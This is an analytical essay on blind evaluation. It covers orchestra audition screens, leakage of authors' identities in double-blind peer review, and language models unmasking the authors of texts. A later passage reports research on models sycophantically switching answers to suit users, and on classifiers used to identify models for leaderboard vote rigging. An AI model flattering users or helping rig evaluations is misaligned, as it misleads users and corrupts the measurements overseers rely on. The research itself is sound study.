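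The point about the raw data is correct, but Goldin and Rouse had already made it and explained why they did not rely on the raw comparison. Pallesen accepts that a change in the pool of candidates could have confounded that comparison.

He found only one p-value below 0.05 in the main regression table, 0.042 for finals. A p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if there were no effect. He multiplied it by eight, the number of columns in the table, to get about 0.33. This corrects for the few low p-values that someone who runs many tests will get by luck. Eight seems too many, because the columns cover four kinds of round, each analysed twice. Multiplying by four gives 0.17, which still isn't significant.

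He didn't mention a later table in which Goldin and Rouse guessed sex from census data on first names instead of using their own judgement. In that table, the gain in preliminaries is 13.9 points with a standard error of 6.6, just past the usual threshold for statistical significance. But the loss in semifinals is also just significant, and the gain in finals drops by half, to 16 points. The table doesn't resolve the study's problems, but it does make "no statistically significant evidence" slightly too strong.

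Andrew Gelman, a statistician at Columbia University, read the paper after seeing Pallesen's post and largely agreed with it. In passages that Hot Air quotes, he wrote that the data were "too noisy to form any strong conclusions". He particularly objected to the claim in the paper's conclusion that almost all the estimates were economically significant, meaning large enough to matter. Small, noisy samples tend to produce large estimates whether or not the effect is large. If a screen raised a woman's chance in the final by 5 percentage points, a study with a standard error of 18 points would be off by more than 20 points about a quarter of the time.

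Gelman at first couldn't find where in the paper the 50% came from. He later found the table and added that nobody should put such a number in a conclusion without its standard error. He was fairly gentle about blame, calling 2000 "the stone age in our understanding of statistical errors", according to Reason's *A Famous Study Found That Blind Auditions Reduced Sexism in the Orchestra*.

Christina Hoff Sommers of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, brought the dispute to a wider audience that October in the Wall Street Journal. *Blind Audition Statistics* (2019) reproduces an extract in which she wrote that the paper has multiple warnings about small samples and contradictory results, but that few readers seem to have noticed them.

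The study's abstract warns of large standard errors and "one persistent effect in the opposite direction", and its conclusion repeats both warnings. *From the Archives* (2019) quotes Gelman as saying that the objections weren't new, because the evidence "was all in plain sight".

But Goldin and Rouse also made the bold claims easy to find. In the abstract of a 1997 draft, they reported the 50% figure and the severalfold increase without caveats, and attributed between 30% and 55% of the rise in women among new hires to screens. By 2000 they had dropped the upper end of that range, made the abstract cautious, and moved the 50% figure to the last paragraph, where they gave no standard error and where readers picked it up.

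The finding lost its qualifications as others repeated it. Goldin and Rouse had written that the screen helped women advance from "certain preliminary rounds", but a Harvard Kennedy School summary of their paper opens by stating flatly that blind auditions reduce sex-biased hiring. The critics were no more careful. Hot Air described the finding as orchestras being 50% more likely to hire women, and Reason described it as a 50% improvement in female candidates' odds, but neither said which round this applied to. The paper's estimate of the effect on being hired was about one percentage point, and nowhere near statistically significant.

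Goldin replied in an interview with the columnist Faye Flam, whose article appeared in The Japan Times. She explained that the 50% came from musicians who had auditioned both with and without a screen, and that it applied only to certain stages, as the paper says. Screens might attract a different and more diverse set of applicants, so the musicians who did both offered a kind of natural experiment. Her reply explains where the number came from but doesn't answer the criticism that it is too uncertain to quote.

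Flam thought it fair to complain that the paper was unclear about its calculations, but added that noisy data don't prove there was no effect or no discrimination. She is right, and her point counts against Pallesen's title, since a belief can lack good evidence without being false. She also cited the Hubble telescope's results as a similar finding, but they offer less support than she suggests, because women's lead in Hubble's first anonymous round depended on one or two proposals.

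### Discrimination, screens and the size of the effect

People arguing about the study have often conflated three claims for which the evidence differs: that juries discriminated against women, that screens reduced the discrimination, and that the size of the reduction is known.

Some of the best evidence that women faced discrimination comes from outside the audition records. Goldin and Rouse describe famous conductors who said openly that women were worse players, and European orchestras with stated policies of not hiring them. They also checked whether orchestras had a practical reason to prefer men, since a player at the Vienna Philharmonic had argued that pregnancies would force it to pay for substitutes. In the American rosters from 1960 to 1996, women took 0.067 leaves of absence a year and men took 0.061, and they stayed about equally long. An orchestra that avoided women on these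 grounds was therefore acting on a mistaken belief or a dislike of women.

Only 10 of the auditions took place before 1970, so the records barely cover the period when bias against women was at its worst. In later unscreened rounds women did about as well as men, which might mean that juries had become fair. It might also mean that only the strongest women auditioned because they expected a harder time, in which case equal success rates would hide a bias. Telling these explanations apart would require a measure of how well each person played that was independent of the jury.

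Whether screens helped is harder to settle, partly because attitudes were changing at the same time. Sommers argued, in a passage quoted in The College Fix's *New research pokes holes in famous study on gender bias*, that changing attitudes may have led orchestras to adopt screens, and that those attitudes, rather than the screens, may have helped women. Women also advanced without screens in law, in medicine and at the Cleveland Orchestra, which never used one.

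She could have added the example of the New York Philharmonic. Goldin and Rouse repeat a remark attributed to Zubin Mehta, "I just don't think women should be in an orchestra." Yet women made up about 45% of the players the Philharmonic hired while he was its music director. Fang and O'Flaherty, who worked out the names of eight of the anonymised orchestras, list its finals as unscreened, so Mehta could see whom he was choosing. Screens in the earlier rounds may have brought more women to those finals, but Mehta didn't have to choose them.

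Goldin and Rouse anticipated part of this objection. They tested whether orchestras with more women adopted screens sooner and found no sign of it. They also remark that an orchestra keen to hire women would do better without a screen, because it could then make sure of hiring them. This is a good point about deliberate favouritism but a weaker answer to Sommers, because an orchestra can become more open-minded before its membership changes, and the share of women already there wouldn't show that.

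Data on Asian musicians give the case for screens some support. Fang and O'Flaherty used the rosters to count players with Asian surnames, and found that orchestras hired about four times as many Asian musicians with screens as without them, after adjusting for the year and the orchestra. Screens were also associated with a 0.57 percentage point increase in the Asian share of members, or about half a player in an orchestra of 100. Both results are statistically significant. Unlike Goldin and Rouse's roster analysis, this one compares orchestras within the same year, so a surge in Asian hiring common to all orchestras can't explain the results.

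Fang and O'Flaherty's finding calls for some caution. Only seven orchestras changed policy in the period, and a player hired in one year stays on the list for decades, so the hundreds of yearly observations contain much less independent information than their number suggests. The standard errors are therefore probably too small. Fang and O'Flaherty also had no data on who applied, and they say that part of the increase may have come from more Asian musicians auditioning. They argue that this would still be a benefit of the screens if musicians had previously stayed away because they expected discrimination.

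If a screen keeps a jury from telling a player's sex, the jury can't use that information in that round, whichever sex it would have favored. We don't need statistics to show this, but we do need them to find out which sex juries had been favoring and by how much, which can vary by place and decade.

Sommers cited a 2017 Australian government trial that fits this pattern. More than 2,000 public service managers chose candidates from résumés, some with the applicant's sex disguised. The researchers expected disguise to help women, but it made managers less likely to shortlist them. The trial doesn't really contradict Goldin and Rouse, although Reason presents it that way, because Australian managers in 2017 may have been favouring women, while American juries in 1975 were holding them back. But it is a good reason not to assume the orchestra result applies to other employers.

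The critics are right about the size of the effect. The 50%, the severalfold increase and the 30% are each compatible with no effect and with a very large one. An orchestra can still sensibly use screens without knowing how large the effect is. Screens cost little, and according to The Japan Times, orchestras introduced them to stop conductors from choosing their own students and favourites, which is a good enough reason to use them whatever their effect on women's chances.

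Outsiders can do little more to resolve the dispute over the audition records. Goldin and Rouse promised the orchestras confidentiality because the files include conductors' remarks about people who still worked there. They say they are not allowed to share the data, so every critic has worked from the published tables. Nobody else can recheck how Goldin and Rouse coded sex, try a model that distinguishes between specific rounds, or calculate standard errors that account properly for repeated entries by the same musician. Fang and O'Flaherty could largely rebuild the rosters from public concert programmes, but they had no equivalent of the audition files. A better answer has to come from new auditions, such as the French ones in *Orchestrating Equality of Opportunities* (2024).

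## A later test with French orchestra auditions

Maxime Parodi, Hélène Périvier and colleagues collected the audition records of 13 French orchestras for *Orchestrating Equality of Opportunities*. The records cover 12,521 individual performances in 322 competitions for permanent jobs between 2001 and 2021. The main finding is that juries who could see the players favoured whichever sex was usual for the instrument, so a screen can help either women or men.

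The team had first hoped to repeat the American study. *Écouter sans voir* (Hatzipetrou-Andronikou, Périvier and colleagues, 2015) reported a pilot with five orchestras in the Paris region. The American method relied on orchestras changing their policy, but only one of the five had made a usable change, and it had held too few auditions. Women were 41% of the pilot's 1,244 candidates but only 6 of the 34 people hired. Their share held up until the second round and then fell, around the time orchestras remove the screen.

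Hatzipetrou-Andronikou and colleagues declined to conclude that the screen had protected women. That was wise, because much of the gap disappeared in the larger set of records, where women were 47.5% of candidates and 43% of those hired.

### Screening the early rounds only

French orchestras usually fill permanent posts through a three-round competition. Syndeac's *Convention collective nationale des entreprises artistiques et culturelles* (2015), a national labour agreement for arts companies, requires a screen in the first round and lets each orchestra decide whether to use one in later rounds. Musicians who have worked in the orchestra for at least a year can skip the first round.

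Ravet, Hatzipetrou-Andronikou and colleagues (2025), in *À l’aveugle ?*, a companion article by the same team, describe what 24 orchestras do:

| Rounds with a screen | Orchestras |
|---|---|
| First only | 11 |
| First, and sometimes the second | 1 |
| First two, but not the final | 8 |
| Every round | 4 |

Most American orchestras also take the screen down in later rounds, according to the National Alliance for Audition Support's *Orchestrating a Better Future* (2021). The alliance, which includes the League of American Orchestras, recommends keeping it up for every round.

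British orchestras mostly don't use screens. Sergeant and Himonides (2019), in *Orchestrated Sex*, explain that the best candidates go on to play as many as six trials with the orchestra, where everyone can see them, so a screen at the audition wouldn't serve its purpose. That conclusion seems hasty, because a screen could still affect who gets a trial.

### Three comparisons in one

Suppose juries who can see the players pass fewer female trombonists than male ones. The juries may be biased, or the women in those rounds may have played less well. Parodi and colleagues separated these explanations with three comparisons:

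1. They compared women's chances of advancing with men's.
2. They checked how that gap differed between rounds with and without a screen. If juries behind a screen judge only the playing, the gap there shows which group played better, and any change without the screen is due to what the jury saw.
3. They tested whether the change depended on the share of women among players of the instrument in French orchestras, which ranges from about 1% to 85%.

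The analysis excludes first rounds, which made up 9,170 of the performances. Juries use these rounds to eliminate weak candidates quickly, and a musician who fails one first round tends to fail others, so the results aren't independent. In later rounds the candidates are closer in ability, and a bias is more likely to decide who advances.

They also left out any round that followed an unscreened one, because a biased jury might already have changed the group of candidates. They worried about counting the same bias twice. Bias could also have been harder to detect, since women who get past a jury that is hard on them should be unusually good and do well in the next round.

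Finally, they picked one performance at random for each remaining musician. This left 1,339 performances, 44.7% of them by women.

### What the coefficients imply

The model is a mixed-effects logistic regression that predicts the odds of advancing, meaning the chance of advancing divided by the chance of being eliminated. It allows for some orchestras advancing a larger share of candidates than others, and adjusts for the number of candidates in the round.

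Most of the terms cancel when a woman is compared with a man on the same instrument in the same round. If s is the share of women on the instrument, the logarithm of her odds divided by his is:

```
with a screen:     0.57 - 1.57 × s
without a screen:  (0.57 - 1.42) + (-1.57 + 3.60) × s
                   = -0.85 + 2.03 × s
```

For an instrument with 10% women, the first line gives 0.57 − 0.157, or 0.413, and e to that power is about 1.51. A woman's odds are therefore about one and a half times a man's behind a screen. The same calculation for other cases gives:

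| Share of women on the instrument | Woman's odds relative to a man's, screen | No screen |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (similar to the French horn) | 1.51 | 0.52 |
| 40% (similar to the cello) | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| 60% (similar to the flute) | 0.69 | 1.44 |
| 75% | 0.54 | 1.96 |

In the model, a woman on the 10% instrument has a 37% chance of advancing from a screened round with eight candidates at a typical orchestra, compared with 28% for a man. If the jury can see them, her chance falls to 24% and his rises to 38%. On the 75% instrument, men do better behind the screen, by 39% to 26%, and women do better without it, by 50% to 34%.

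Parodi and colleagues explain the results of the screened auditions as a survivor effect. Girls who take up the trombone meet more discouragement than boys do, so the women still playing it when they audition tend to be very good. Men who play the flute or harp may experience something similar. One male musician told the interviewers that the women who had joined his orchestra's brass section were far better than they needed to be, and that they had almost been required to be better than the men.

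The evidence for the survivor effect is fairly weak. Its coefficient is −1.57 with a standard error of 0.94, so it is significant only at the 10% level. The evidence that seeing the players changes the pattern is stronger, with a coefficient of 3.60, a standard error of 1.38 and a p-value of about 0.009.

Those standard errors are probably a little too small, because the 1,339 performances come from only 13 orchestras and about two dozen instruments. The model allows orchestras to differ in how many candidates they pass, but not in how they treat women on male-dominated instruments. The figures for 75% also depend heavily on assuming a straight line, since the records include only two competitions for the harp, the instrument with the highest share of women.

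Parodi and colleagues' summary figure doesn't match their table. They write that each 10% rise in the share of women multiplies a woman's odds relative to a man's by 1.47 in unscreened rounds. They seem to mean ten percentage points, but their coefficients give a factor of e^0.203, or about 1.22. A rough 95% interval, calculated from the published standard errors, runs from 1.0 to 1.5.

The 1.47 probably comes from the 3.60 term, which gives 1.43 per ten points. That term measures how much faster the odds ratio rises without a screen than with one, and the paper's interval for 1.47 is as wide as the term's standard error implies. The mistake doesn't affect the main finding, but 1.22 is the better figure for auditions where juries can see the players.

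### Whether the comparison is fair

Parodi and colleagues assume that musicians don't choose auditions based on whether there is a screen. They argue that permanent jobs are too rare for anyone to be choosy. However, two thirds of the musicians in their records entered only one competition. Some may have auditioned abroad or at the many orchestras outside the study. Ravet and colleagues accept that musicians choose orchestras by location, prestige and repertoire, but not by their use of screens.

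This kind of choice could produce the main result only if it differed by sex and instrument. For instance, if the best female trombonists preferred orchestras that keep the screen up, they would do well there and the women elsewhere would do worse, even if no jury was biased. Since nearly every orchestra screens the first round, candidates would have to know and care whether the later rounds are screened. Some may well do so, but this seems unlikely to account for most of the effect.

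The study also assumes that the screen hides who is playing. If juries sometimes recognise the player anyway, some of their bias will carry over into the screened rounds, and the study will probably understate the effect of seeing the players. Ravet and colleagues add that a screened jury judges mainly instrumental technique, which is only part of an orchestral player's job. But this could explain the results only if men were better at the rest of the job among trombonists and women were better at it among flautists.

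A more serious concern is that the screened and unscreened rounds may not be alike. The screened rounds are mostly second rounds, while the unscreened ones also include finals from orchestras that screen the first two rounds. A final may include playing with the orchestra, and the model doesn't include which round a performance came from. Orchestras also rarely changed their policy, so the study partly compares different orchestras. Those that take the screen down early may have more traditional juries than those that keep it up. If so, the estimates would exaggerate the effect of taking the screen down earlier at the other orchestras.

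Juries may also favour people they know. In Ravet and colleagues' figures, 237 of the 2,418 second-round candidates, about one in ten, had skipped the first round, generally because they already belonged to the orchestra. Others had played with it as substitutes. Nearly all of these insiders on the trombone are likely to be men, so a jury that favoured familiar colleagues would seem to favour men, even if it held no stereotype about women trombonists. The model has no term for whether the jury knew the candidate. A screen would reduce this favouritism too, but the result might be weaker evidence about stereotypes than Parodi and colleagues suggest.

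### How it differs from the American study

The French study includes each musician only once, so it can't compare musicians with themselves, as Goldin and Rouse did. It instead uses the screened rounds to measure how well each group plays. It also leaves out first rounds, and Goldin and Rouse's 50% figure came from preliminary rounds, so the study can't confirm or refute that figure.

The French study's main contribution is to show that the effect of a screen may depend on the instrument. Goldin and Rouse mostly estimated an average effect on women across all instruments. If seeing the players hurts women who play brass and helps women who play the flute, that average could be close to zero even when juries are strongly biased. This might be one reason the American estimates were so imprecise, though their small samples are enough to explain that. The French study's central estimate is also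 statistically stronger than any of the main American ones.

It is less clear whether screens increase the number of women hired. Ravet and colleagues expect them to, because they count ten instruments on which bias holds women back and only two, the flute and the harp, on which it holds men back. But orchestras hire far more violinists than tuba players. Violins and violas account for 129 of the 325 competitions in their version of the records, and women hold 56% of the violin jobs and 51% of the viola jobs. Ravet and colleagues treat these instruments as roughly balanced and unaffected by the screen. That doesn't quite match the fitted line, which puts a female violinist's odds at 0.73 times a man's with a screen and 1.33 times a man's without one.

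The line is too imprecise to show what happens to violinists. If it is right, screens might bring more women into the brass section and fewer into the strings, with little change in the total. The study measures who advances from a round and doesn't estimate how a fully screened competition affects who gets the job. The team plans to compare the people selected when a screen is used in every round, in some rounds or in none, according to *Research Project on Orchestras, discriminations and gender*, a page from ANR, the French agency that funded the work.

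The same pattern may not hold outside orchestras. Parodi and colleagues cite studies of French competitive exams in which women in male-dominated subjects such as mathematics did better in the oral exam, where the jury could see them, than in the anonymous written one. Parodi and colleagues point out that the two exams may test different skills. But the juries may also have wanted to help the under-represented sex.

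### Why jurors want to see the finalists

Ravet and colleagues carried out 20 in-depth interviews with orchestra managers, competition organisers and musicians who sit on juries. Almost everyone supported the screen their own orchestra used, mainly because it stopped jurors from favouring people they knew. Some orchestras also had a practical reason to use it, because jurors find it easier to ring the bell to stop a player they can't see, sometimes after barely a minute, which helps in a crowded first round.

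Most didn't want the screen to stay up until the end. They felt they needed to see a candidate's stage presence and get some idea of whether the person would fit in, since members of a section may sit side by side for 40 years. One organiser thought this mattered most for solo posts. According to PRODIGE, the research project behind the study, 66% of the competitions were for solo posts, although the French system treats every wind and percussion player as a soloist.

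One musician said that the point was to see how a person plays, and that who is playing doesn't matter, but the two may be hard to separate. *(Dis)agreement on Sight-Singing Assessment of Undergraduate Musicians*, a study of how people judge musical performance, cites a meta-analysis which found that what listeners see is an important part of how they perceive music. A juror may think a trombonist lacks presence partly because she doesn't look like the trombonists the juror is used to.

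The managers who screen every round gave almost the opposite account. One said that the screen stops jurors from favouring substitutes and lets them give good marks to their own students when they might otherwise hesitate. She said it also keeps them from favouring or rejecting women, and from judging candidates by their weight or a disability. She admitted that her orchestra takes a risk by hiring someone it has only heard.

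Her orchestra deals with that risk by giving the winner a one-year contract before making the job permanent. That year seems a better time to judge whether someone fits in than a few minutes on stage. Colleagues can still be biased, and turning someone down at the end of the year is much harder on both sides than eliminating a finalist. But they can watch the musician work over many concerts, so they have less need to rely on what a trombonist usually looks like.

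## How often the hidden identity leaks through

Leakage means that a judge learns or correctly guesses the hidden fact from what is still visible. The French study relied on the screen to hide the players, and double-blind review relies on reviewers being unable to tell who wrote a paper once the names are gone. Either safeguard can fail without anyone noticing. A juror who recognises a former student behind the screen doesn't have to mention it, and the organisers can't tell from the numbered marks that it happened.

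### Guesses, luck and confidence

The simplest test is to ask judges to guess and compare their success with what luck would produce. Suppose 100 reviewers read an anonymous paper and choose its author from a list of five names, and 40 choose correctly. If k of them recognised the author and the others picked at random, a fifth of the others would also be right:

```
k + (100 - k) / 5 = 40
k = 25
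```

So 25 reviewers recognised the author, and 15 of the other 75 were lucky.

How often a guess is right by chance depends on how common each answer is, as well as on the number of options. In Ravet and colleagues' records, women were 4.3% of the candidates for trombone posts. A juror who had to guess each trombonist's sex could always say "man" and be right about 96% of the time without hearing anyone play.

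It also helps to ask judges how sure they are. Reviewers who recognised the author should be more confident than those who picked at random, so their confidence helps to separate the 25 from the 15. It also identifies reviewers who are certain but wrong, which matters because someone who wrongly believes that a Nobel laureate wrote a paper may be as generous to it as someone who is right. The best time to ask is after the judge has handed in a score, because the question may start them wondering who the author is.

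### What reviewers guess and look up

*Effectiveness of Anonymization in Double-Blind Review* (Le Goues, Brun and colleagues, 2017) reports a test of this kind at three computer science conferences in 2016. The review forms invited reviewers to name an author if they thought they knew one.

| | ASE | OOPSLA | PLDI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews that correctly named an author | 9.8% | 25.6% | 19.1% |
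| Reviews with a guess where the guess was right | 72% | 85% | 74% |
| Papers where at least one reviewer was right | 25% | 50% | 44% |

Most reviews contained no guess about who wrote the paper, but when reviewers did guess, they were usually right. They had no list to choose from, so few of the correct guesses could have been luck. Experts on a paper's topic guessed more often than other reviewers, but in most comparisons they were no more accurate.

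The true rate of recognition may be higher, because reviewers could skip the question. Le Goues and colleagues, who had run the review process at these conferences and supported double-blind review, think few reviewers skipped it when they had a name in mind. They had no figures for how confident reviewers were, but some committee members reported having been sure a colleague wrote a paper and having been wrong.

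At PLDI, papers were accepted more often when reviewers tried to guess who wrote them. The conference accepted 6.8% of papers for which nobody guessed, 22.3% of those with a correct guess and 25% of those with only wrong guesses. Le Goues and colleagues suggest that reviewers were more likely to attribute good work to researchers they knew. Reviewers may also have favored papers they believed came from someone well known, whether or not they were right. At ASE, guessing made no significant difference to acceptance.

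ASE also asked reviewers what had prompted their guesses. The most common answer, with 75 responses, was the paper's topic, which authors can't hide. References to earlier work, data or code came next, with 31, though authors can remove careless references to their own code. In another 21, reviewers said they had already reviewed the paper or read a draft.

Reviewers can also look a paper up. Rastogi, Stelmakh and colleagues (2022) anonymously surveyed reviewers at two double-blind conferences, ICML 2021 and EC 2021. At ICML, a large machine-learning conference, 36% of respondents said they had deliberately searched online for a paper they were reviewing, as did 42% at EC, a smaller conference on economics and computation.

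Only 16% of ICML's reviewers replied, and those who had searched may have been less willing to answer. But reviewers usually have several papers and could answer yes after searching for just one, so the share of papers searched for was probably smaller than the share of reviewers who said they had searched. Searches also often fail, because only about 36% of ICML's submissions were online before reviewing ended.

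*Double-Anonymous Review for Robotics* (2024) reports one critic's charge that hiding names is mostly "review theater" because identities are so hard to obscure, but it also cites evidence that anonymity works fairly well, though imperfectly. The randomised trials are evidence against the claim that hiding names does little. They compared visible names with names hidden as well as a real conference or journal could hide them, so their results include any leakage. If some of the blinded reviewers knew who the authors were, the trials probably underestimate how much names matter.

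### What language models recognise

Software has been able to identify papers' authors for years. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2003 program that did so 40% to 45% of the time from a paper's citations alone. Later programs that also used the text reached 73%. Much of this work had the software choose from a limited list of candidates.

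Gloire and Mitra (2026), in *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review*, gave language models even less information, showing them only a paper's title and abstract and five possible authors from the same field. The better of two older open models ranked the true author first 42% of the time. By the calculation above, that is equivalent to recognising 28% of the authors and guessing the rest.

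Twenty researchers tried the same task on five papers each and were right 11% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from random guessing. They ranked the true author last in 39% of cases, about twice the rate expected by chance. Something about the lists may have misled them, perhaps better-known decoys. Comparing the models with chance is therefore a better guide to their ability than comparing them with these researchers, whom they outperformed nearly fourfold. The researchers were also far too confident, at 49% on average.

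Desai and colleagues gave models no list of candidate authors and no web access. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, correctly named a co-author for 46% of about 120 new papers on language processing. These were public preprints, so some may have contained clues that a conference would have required authors to remove. But when a paper didn't cite its authors' own work, the model still succeeded 42% of the time.

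An earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5, was also tested on 34 papers to see how much of its success came from knowing who works on what. When it had only five keywords and named two researchers in the area, it named an author of the paper 12% of the time. It identified an author 53% of the time from the title and abstract, and 76% of the time from the full text. Rewriting a paper to disguise its style doesn't help much if the ideas give the authors away. When another model rewrote papers this way, Opus 5.5's accuracy on the larger set fell only from 35% to 31%.

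Reviewers are just as easy to identify. Fable 5.2 correctly named the writer of 55% of 15,136 ICML 2020 reviews that had never been public. On a sample of these reviews, its accuracy rose to 76% when it could choose from the conference's published list of reviewers. Its confidence scores were also a good guide to which guesses were right. On the recent public texts in the study, 87% of the guesses it made with at least 25% confidence were correct.

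Among human reviewers, this affects only those who ask a model. But many reviewers already search for papers, and pasting an abstract into a chatbot takes no more effort. A model that reviews papers itself may recognize who wrote them without looking anything up.

### Why famous authors may be the least protected

Well-known researchers have given more talks, published more papers and left more writing online for a model to learn from. Rastogi and colleagues found that authors at higher-ranked institutions were more likely to post their papers before review ended. Among ICML reviewers whose assigned paper was online, 10.9% had already seen it if it came from a top-ten institution, compared with 7.2% if it came from elsewhere.

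Suppose reviewers give a famous author's paper an extra point and, when names are hidden, still recognise half of the famous authors but none of the unknown ones. Hiding the names cuts the average advantage from one point to half a point. Reviewers who usually recognise the leading names may also assume that an unfamiliar paper is by an unknown author, in which case anonymity would offer the least protection where prestige bias is strongest.

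The evidence on models mostly suggests that better-known writers are easier to identify. Fable 5.2 identified 4% of stories by writers with no profile on Goodreads, a book-rating site, and every story by writers with more than 10,000 ratings there. Among ICML reviewers, it identified 76% of reviews by people it described as very familiar and none by people it described as unfamiliar. But its success rate correlated only weakly with a reviewer's citation count (0.11), and more strongly with how often the reviewer's name appeared online near the name of a machine-learning conference (0.31).

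Gloire and Mitra found that their models narrowed down senior and junior authors about equally well, and concluded that prominence didn't explain the results. But their test compared the most and least published co-authors of the same paper. A junior author may be easy to pick out because a famous co-author's research is recognisable, so the result is weak evidence about papers whose authors are all unknown.

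### Footsteps, greetings and a mirror

Orchestras have more control over what the judge perceives. French orchestras use numbers instead of names and carpets to muffle footsteps, and they often forbid anyone to speak to the candidate during the audition. Ravet and colleagues report that candidates and jurors may have separate routes and toilets, and must switch off phones and smartwatches. Some orchestras don't let candidates warm up on stage, because a candidate could play a few notes that a cooperating juror would recognize.

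Women who joined French orchestras when almost all the players were men told stories of walking on in heavy shoes and not answering when a juror called out "bonjour". Some jurors were surprised to learn that they had chosen a woman, which suggests that the screen worked. In other stories people defeated the screen, in one case with a mirrored ceiling. These are anecdotes, so they show how a screen can fail but not how often.

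Goldin and Rouse argued that screens rarely failed to hide a candidate's identity. A reviewer sees a whole paper, with its author's style, methods and citations, while a juror hears a few minutes of set excerpts that leave little room for individuality. The musicians and managers they spoke to said that jurors couldn't identify most candidates, and that jurors who guessed were more often wrong than right. Even if one juror recognised a player, the rest of the committee usually wouldn't.

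The argument about excerpts is convincing, but the interviews are weaker evidence than a test. Jurors could also be wrong more often than not and still recognise many of the players. Screened preliminary rounds had about 40 candidates on average, so a juror who picked a name at random from the list would be right about 2.5% of the time, and one who was right 30% of the time would be doing much better than chance. To favour one sex, a juror would only need to guess the player's sex, and Goldin and Rouse didn't test whether jurors could do that.

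### Which model wrote the response

An AI response may reveal which model wrote it even without a label. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, users compare two unlabelled responses and see the models' names only after voting. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) describes simple classifiers trained to pick out one model's responses by counting words. On ordinary English prompts, they were right 92% to 96% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With well-chosen prompts, their accuracy exceeded 95% for most models. Classifiers that used only response length were right 63% to 78% of the time.

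Those tests used as many responses from the target model as from all the others combined. On a site with 22 equally common models, a classifier that misses 5% of the target's responses and wrongly flags 5% of the other models' responses would be wrong about slightly more than half of the responses it flags, because 21 of every 22 responses come from other models. Classifiers can still identify models from live responses. In *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025), a classifier correctly sorted 161 of 180 responses from the site itself to prompts that weren't in its training data.

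Until recently, models seemed much worse than trained classifiers at identifying a text's author. *Know Thyself?* (2025) reported that most models rarely recognised their own writing, and that their guesses about which of ten models wrote a text were close to chance. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes earlier findings as mixed. Panickssery and colleagues found some self-recognition, which was associated with a preference for the model's own responses, while Davidson and colleagues found that models picked whichever answer they judged best.

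By late 2026 the strongest models had become very good at identifying which company's model had written a text. Desai and colleagues found that Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon each identified the right company for at least 97% of stories, news articles and opinion pieces by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models. They rarely named the exact model, and they did much worse with texts by other companies' models. They attributed at least 89% of texts by Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, to Claude. A rater that favoured Claude would therefore often favour Kimi by mistake.

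Some of the clues are superficial, like a musician's footsteps behind an audition screen. The models detected that Claude puts spaces around its dashes and that Gemini mixes curly and straight quotation marks. Developers could standardise the punctuation before a rater sees it, but they would have to rewrite the response to remove Claude's dry wit or GPT's habit of hedging.

A model rater may also react to its own writing without reporting that it recognises the text. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) found that models were more certain of the next word after reading their own text than after reading another model's. This finding does not show whether the reaction affects their ratings, but it means that asking a model rater to guess the author may not detect every leak.

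In the feedback training described earlier, both responses come from the same model, so recognising the model gives the rater no reason to prefer one response over the other. This kind of leakage matters more when raters compare different models.

### When the response reveals the user's opinion

Hiding the user's opinion is harder, because the response may repeat it. A response that begins "you are right that heavy pendulums swing faster" shows the rater what the user thinks. An honest response can also reveal the user's opinion by explaining why so many people make that mistake.

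A response can side with a user without openly agreeing, so deleting its first few words isn't enough. According to *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), it can leave out an awkward caveat, match the user's certainty, or guide the user towards the conclusion they already prefer.

*Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) came close to measuring how much a response reveals about what the user wanted. Jiang and colleagues asked 17 models whether everyday choices, such as cleaning up after pets, were good or bad. When a model gave the same answer at least 80% of the time, they started a new conversation in which the user preferred the opposite answer. The models switched to the user's side in 5% to 56% of responses, depending on the model. Jiang and colleagues then tested whether a classifier could detect the switches from the response alone.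 The response shows which side the model took, so anyone who can also tell whether it switched knows what the user wanted.

The models had been told not to mention the user's preference and to write as if answering a neutral question. Even so, given one response that had switched and one that hadn't, the best classifier ranked them correctly about 70% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. Its results ranged from 60% for Gemini models to 88% for Mistral models. Two small language models without special training scored only 59% and 54%.

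These figures may understate the problem, because ordinary responses can include phrases like "you're right" and today's strongest models would probably be better at spotting the switch. Some of the signal may also come from the answer itself. A rater who reads that cleaning up after pets is a bad idea might suspect that the user wanted to hear that, however neutral the wording.

Developers can run the guessing test here too. They could write prompts in which half the users hold each view, delete the stated view before the rater reads the prompt, and ask the rater which view the user holds. Raters who are right 80% of the time do as well as if they recognised the view in 60% of cases and guessed in the rest. Developers would need to repeat the test during training, because the leak can grow. If raters favour agreement whenever they can detect the user's view, responses that reveal the view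 while agreeing with it will win more often, and the model will learn to write more of them.

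## Raters of AI output who are told who wrote it

A rater can sometimes recognise an author from the writing, but a source label removes the need to guess. Labels are also easier to study than style, because researchers can change the label without changing the text. One finance journal did something similar when it sent out the same paper under either a Nobel laureate's name or his little-known co-author's.

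### Human readers

*The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, by Raj, Berg and Seamans, reports the largest set of these experiments. According to Lewis (2026), in *Selling Advice*, it includes 16 preregistered experiments on creative writing with 27,491 participants. Michigan Ross, the business school where Berg works, reports that participants read samples written by ChatGPT, and those who learned this rated them 6.2% lower on average.

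An experiment can easily miss a penalty of that size. In *Know Your Author* (2026), about 250 people each rated one of two short stories. The average rating was 4.72 with a human label, 4.52 with an AI label and 4.37 with no label, and none of the differences was statistically significant. If the three groups were about equal in size, the 95% interval for the gap between the human and AI labels runs from roughly −0.2 to 0.6. A 6.2% penalty would be about 0.3, which is within that interval, so the two results are compatible.

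Labels had a much larger effect when people judged arguments. In *Label Over Logic?* (Nahar, Tripto and colleagues, 2026), 505 Americans read 32 comments on news stories and rated how logical each one was, from 1 to 5. Half the comments contained a fallacy, such as defending a practice because it is traditional. Each participant saw either the same label on every comment or no labels.

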